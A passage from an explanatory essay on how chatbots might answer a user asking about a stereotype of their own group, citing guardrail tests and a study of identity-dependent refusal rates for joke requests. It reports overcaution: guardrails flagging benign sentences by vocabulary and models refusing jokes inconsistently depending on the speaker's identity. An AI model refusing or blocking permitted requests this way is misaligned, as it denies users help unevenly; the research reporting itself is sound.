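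A better reply would describe the joke, who tells it and what evidence exists. For example, the model could write, "There's an old joke about people from Henan stealing manhole covers, and some people from Henan tell it themselves. I don't know of any sound evidence that they're less honest than anyone else. Did something happen, or are you just tired of hearing it?"

This reply corrects the premise without scolding the user, and its last sentence lets the user say whether they want to complain, joke or learn more. Its accuracy depends on what information the model has. If research on the trait exists, the reply should describe it and its limits. For instance, an experiment that counts how many lost wallets people return would be only weak evidence about a province's character.

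Saying who tells the joke is the riskiest part. The models that treated almost any stereotype as common knowledge could easily tell users that their own people make a joke which only outsiders make, and that would be a new and false insult. When a model isn't sure who tells the joke, it should say only that the joke exists. It should also leave the joke out if the user shows no sign of knowing it. For example, if a child asks a smartwatch whether Chinese people are honest, it should answer briefly that every country has honest and dishonest people, and leave out the history of Chinese self-mockery.

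Another risk comes from guardrails, separate models that check a chatbot's input and output for harmful content. Stranisci and colleagues tested three of them on web sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labeled 82.7% of the sentences mentioning East Asians unsafe or controversial, and 37.9% of those mentioning Western Europeans. For two of the three guardrails, including Qwen3Guard, the labels matched fairly well with the results of a simple check for words on a list of sexual terms, so these guardrails may often respond to vocabulary. A guardrail like this could block the reply that openly mentions stealing and let through the calm paragraph about poverty.

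OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, supports the fourth reply in general terms. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organizes the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty counts against both the invented history and the flattery, and care counts against a bare refusal. OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value. A user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of that, but a question that may be a joke is not a clear sign. The update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, and OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. A model would need that judgment to decide whether to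 laugh along with a user from Henan.

### When the user wants to share the joke

Some users who ask why their group is so dishonest are inviting the chatbot to joke with them. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) studied how models' responses to joke requests change with the speaker and the target. They wrote 40 harmless requests and 40 malicious ones, such as a request for a joke that attacks the target for being stupid. They filled in the speaker and the target from 33 identities and sent the requests to five models from 2024 and 2025.

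On average, four of the models refused 71% of requests for jokes by an American about Chinese people, but 41% of those for jokes by a Chinese person about Americans. The fifth, Grok 4, was generally much more permissive. The models also refused requests for a wealthy speaker's jokes about the poor and a White speaker's jokes about Black people more often than the reverse. The researchers counted a response as a refusal whenever it didn't contain the kind of joke requested, even if the model offered a gentler one. Including malicious requests also raised the refusal rates.

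For our purposes, the most useful results concern jokes about the speaker's own group. The researchers calculated a speaker effect:

$$SE(A \to B) = RR(A \to B) - RR(B)$$

$RR(A \to B)$ is the refusal rate for jokes by a member of group $A$ about group $B$, and $RR(B)$ is the rate when the request doesn't mention a speaker. The table gives the effect in percentage points when both groups are the same.

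| Group joking about itself | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −35.0 | −27.5 | −28.8 | −26.3 | −8.8 |
| American | −35.0 | −11.3 | −27.5 | −16.3 | 0.0 |
| Lawyers | −26.3 | −10.0 | −13.8 | −16.3 | 0.0 |
| Software engineers | −27.5 | −2.5 | −15.0 | −5.0 | −2.5 |

Each rate comes from 80 requests, so Claude refused 28 fewer when a Chinese speaker was joking about Chinese people than when the request named no speaker. The models had evidently learned that people may mock their own group more freely, which fits the way members judged reclaimed slurs. This is a good sign for the fourth link in the chain, because a model that treats such jokes as a special case may also be able to explain them. But the same permissiveness could make a model more likely to repeat a stereotype to a member who asked sincerely. The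 study can't show which happens, because it tested only requests for jokes. Also, in many of those requests the speaker was a character in the joke rather than the user.

A second experiment shows how heavily models rely on identity when they guess what a speaker means. Kim and colleagues gave them fixed jokes and asked whether the speaker's intention was benign, malicious or uncertain. When a White speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, the models called it malicious 73.1% of the time. When the speaker and listener swapped places, they called it malicious 44.3% of the time, although the joke was about neither of them. The models rarely chose "uncertain".

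Kim and colleagues want models to refuse malicious requests consistently, whoever makes them, and to look for more context before judging an ambiguous joke. A chatbot talking to a user from Henan can get that context from the user's next message. If the user replies that they have already sold the manhole cover outside, the chatbot can safely play along with the joke, for example by asking how much they got for it.
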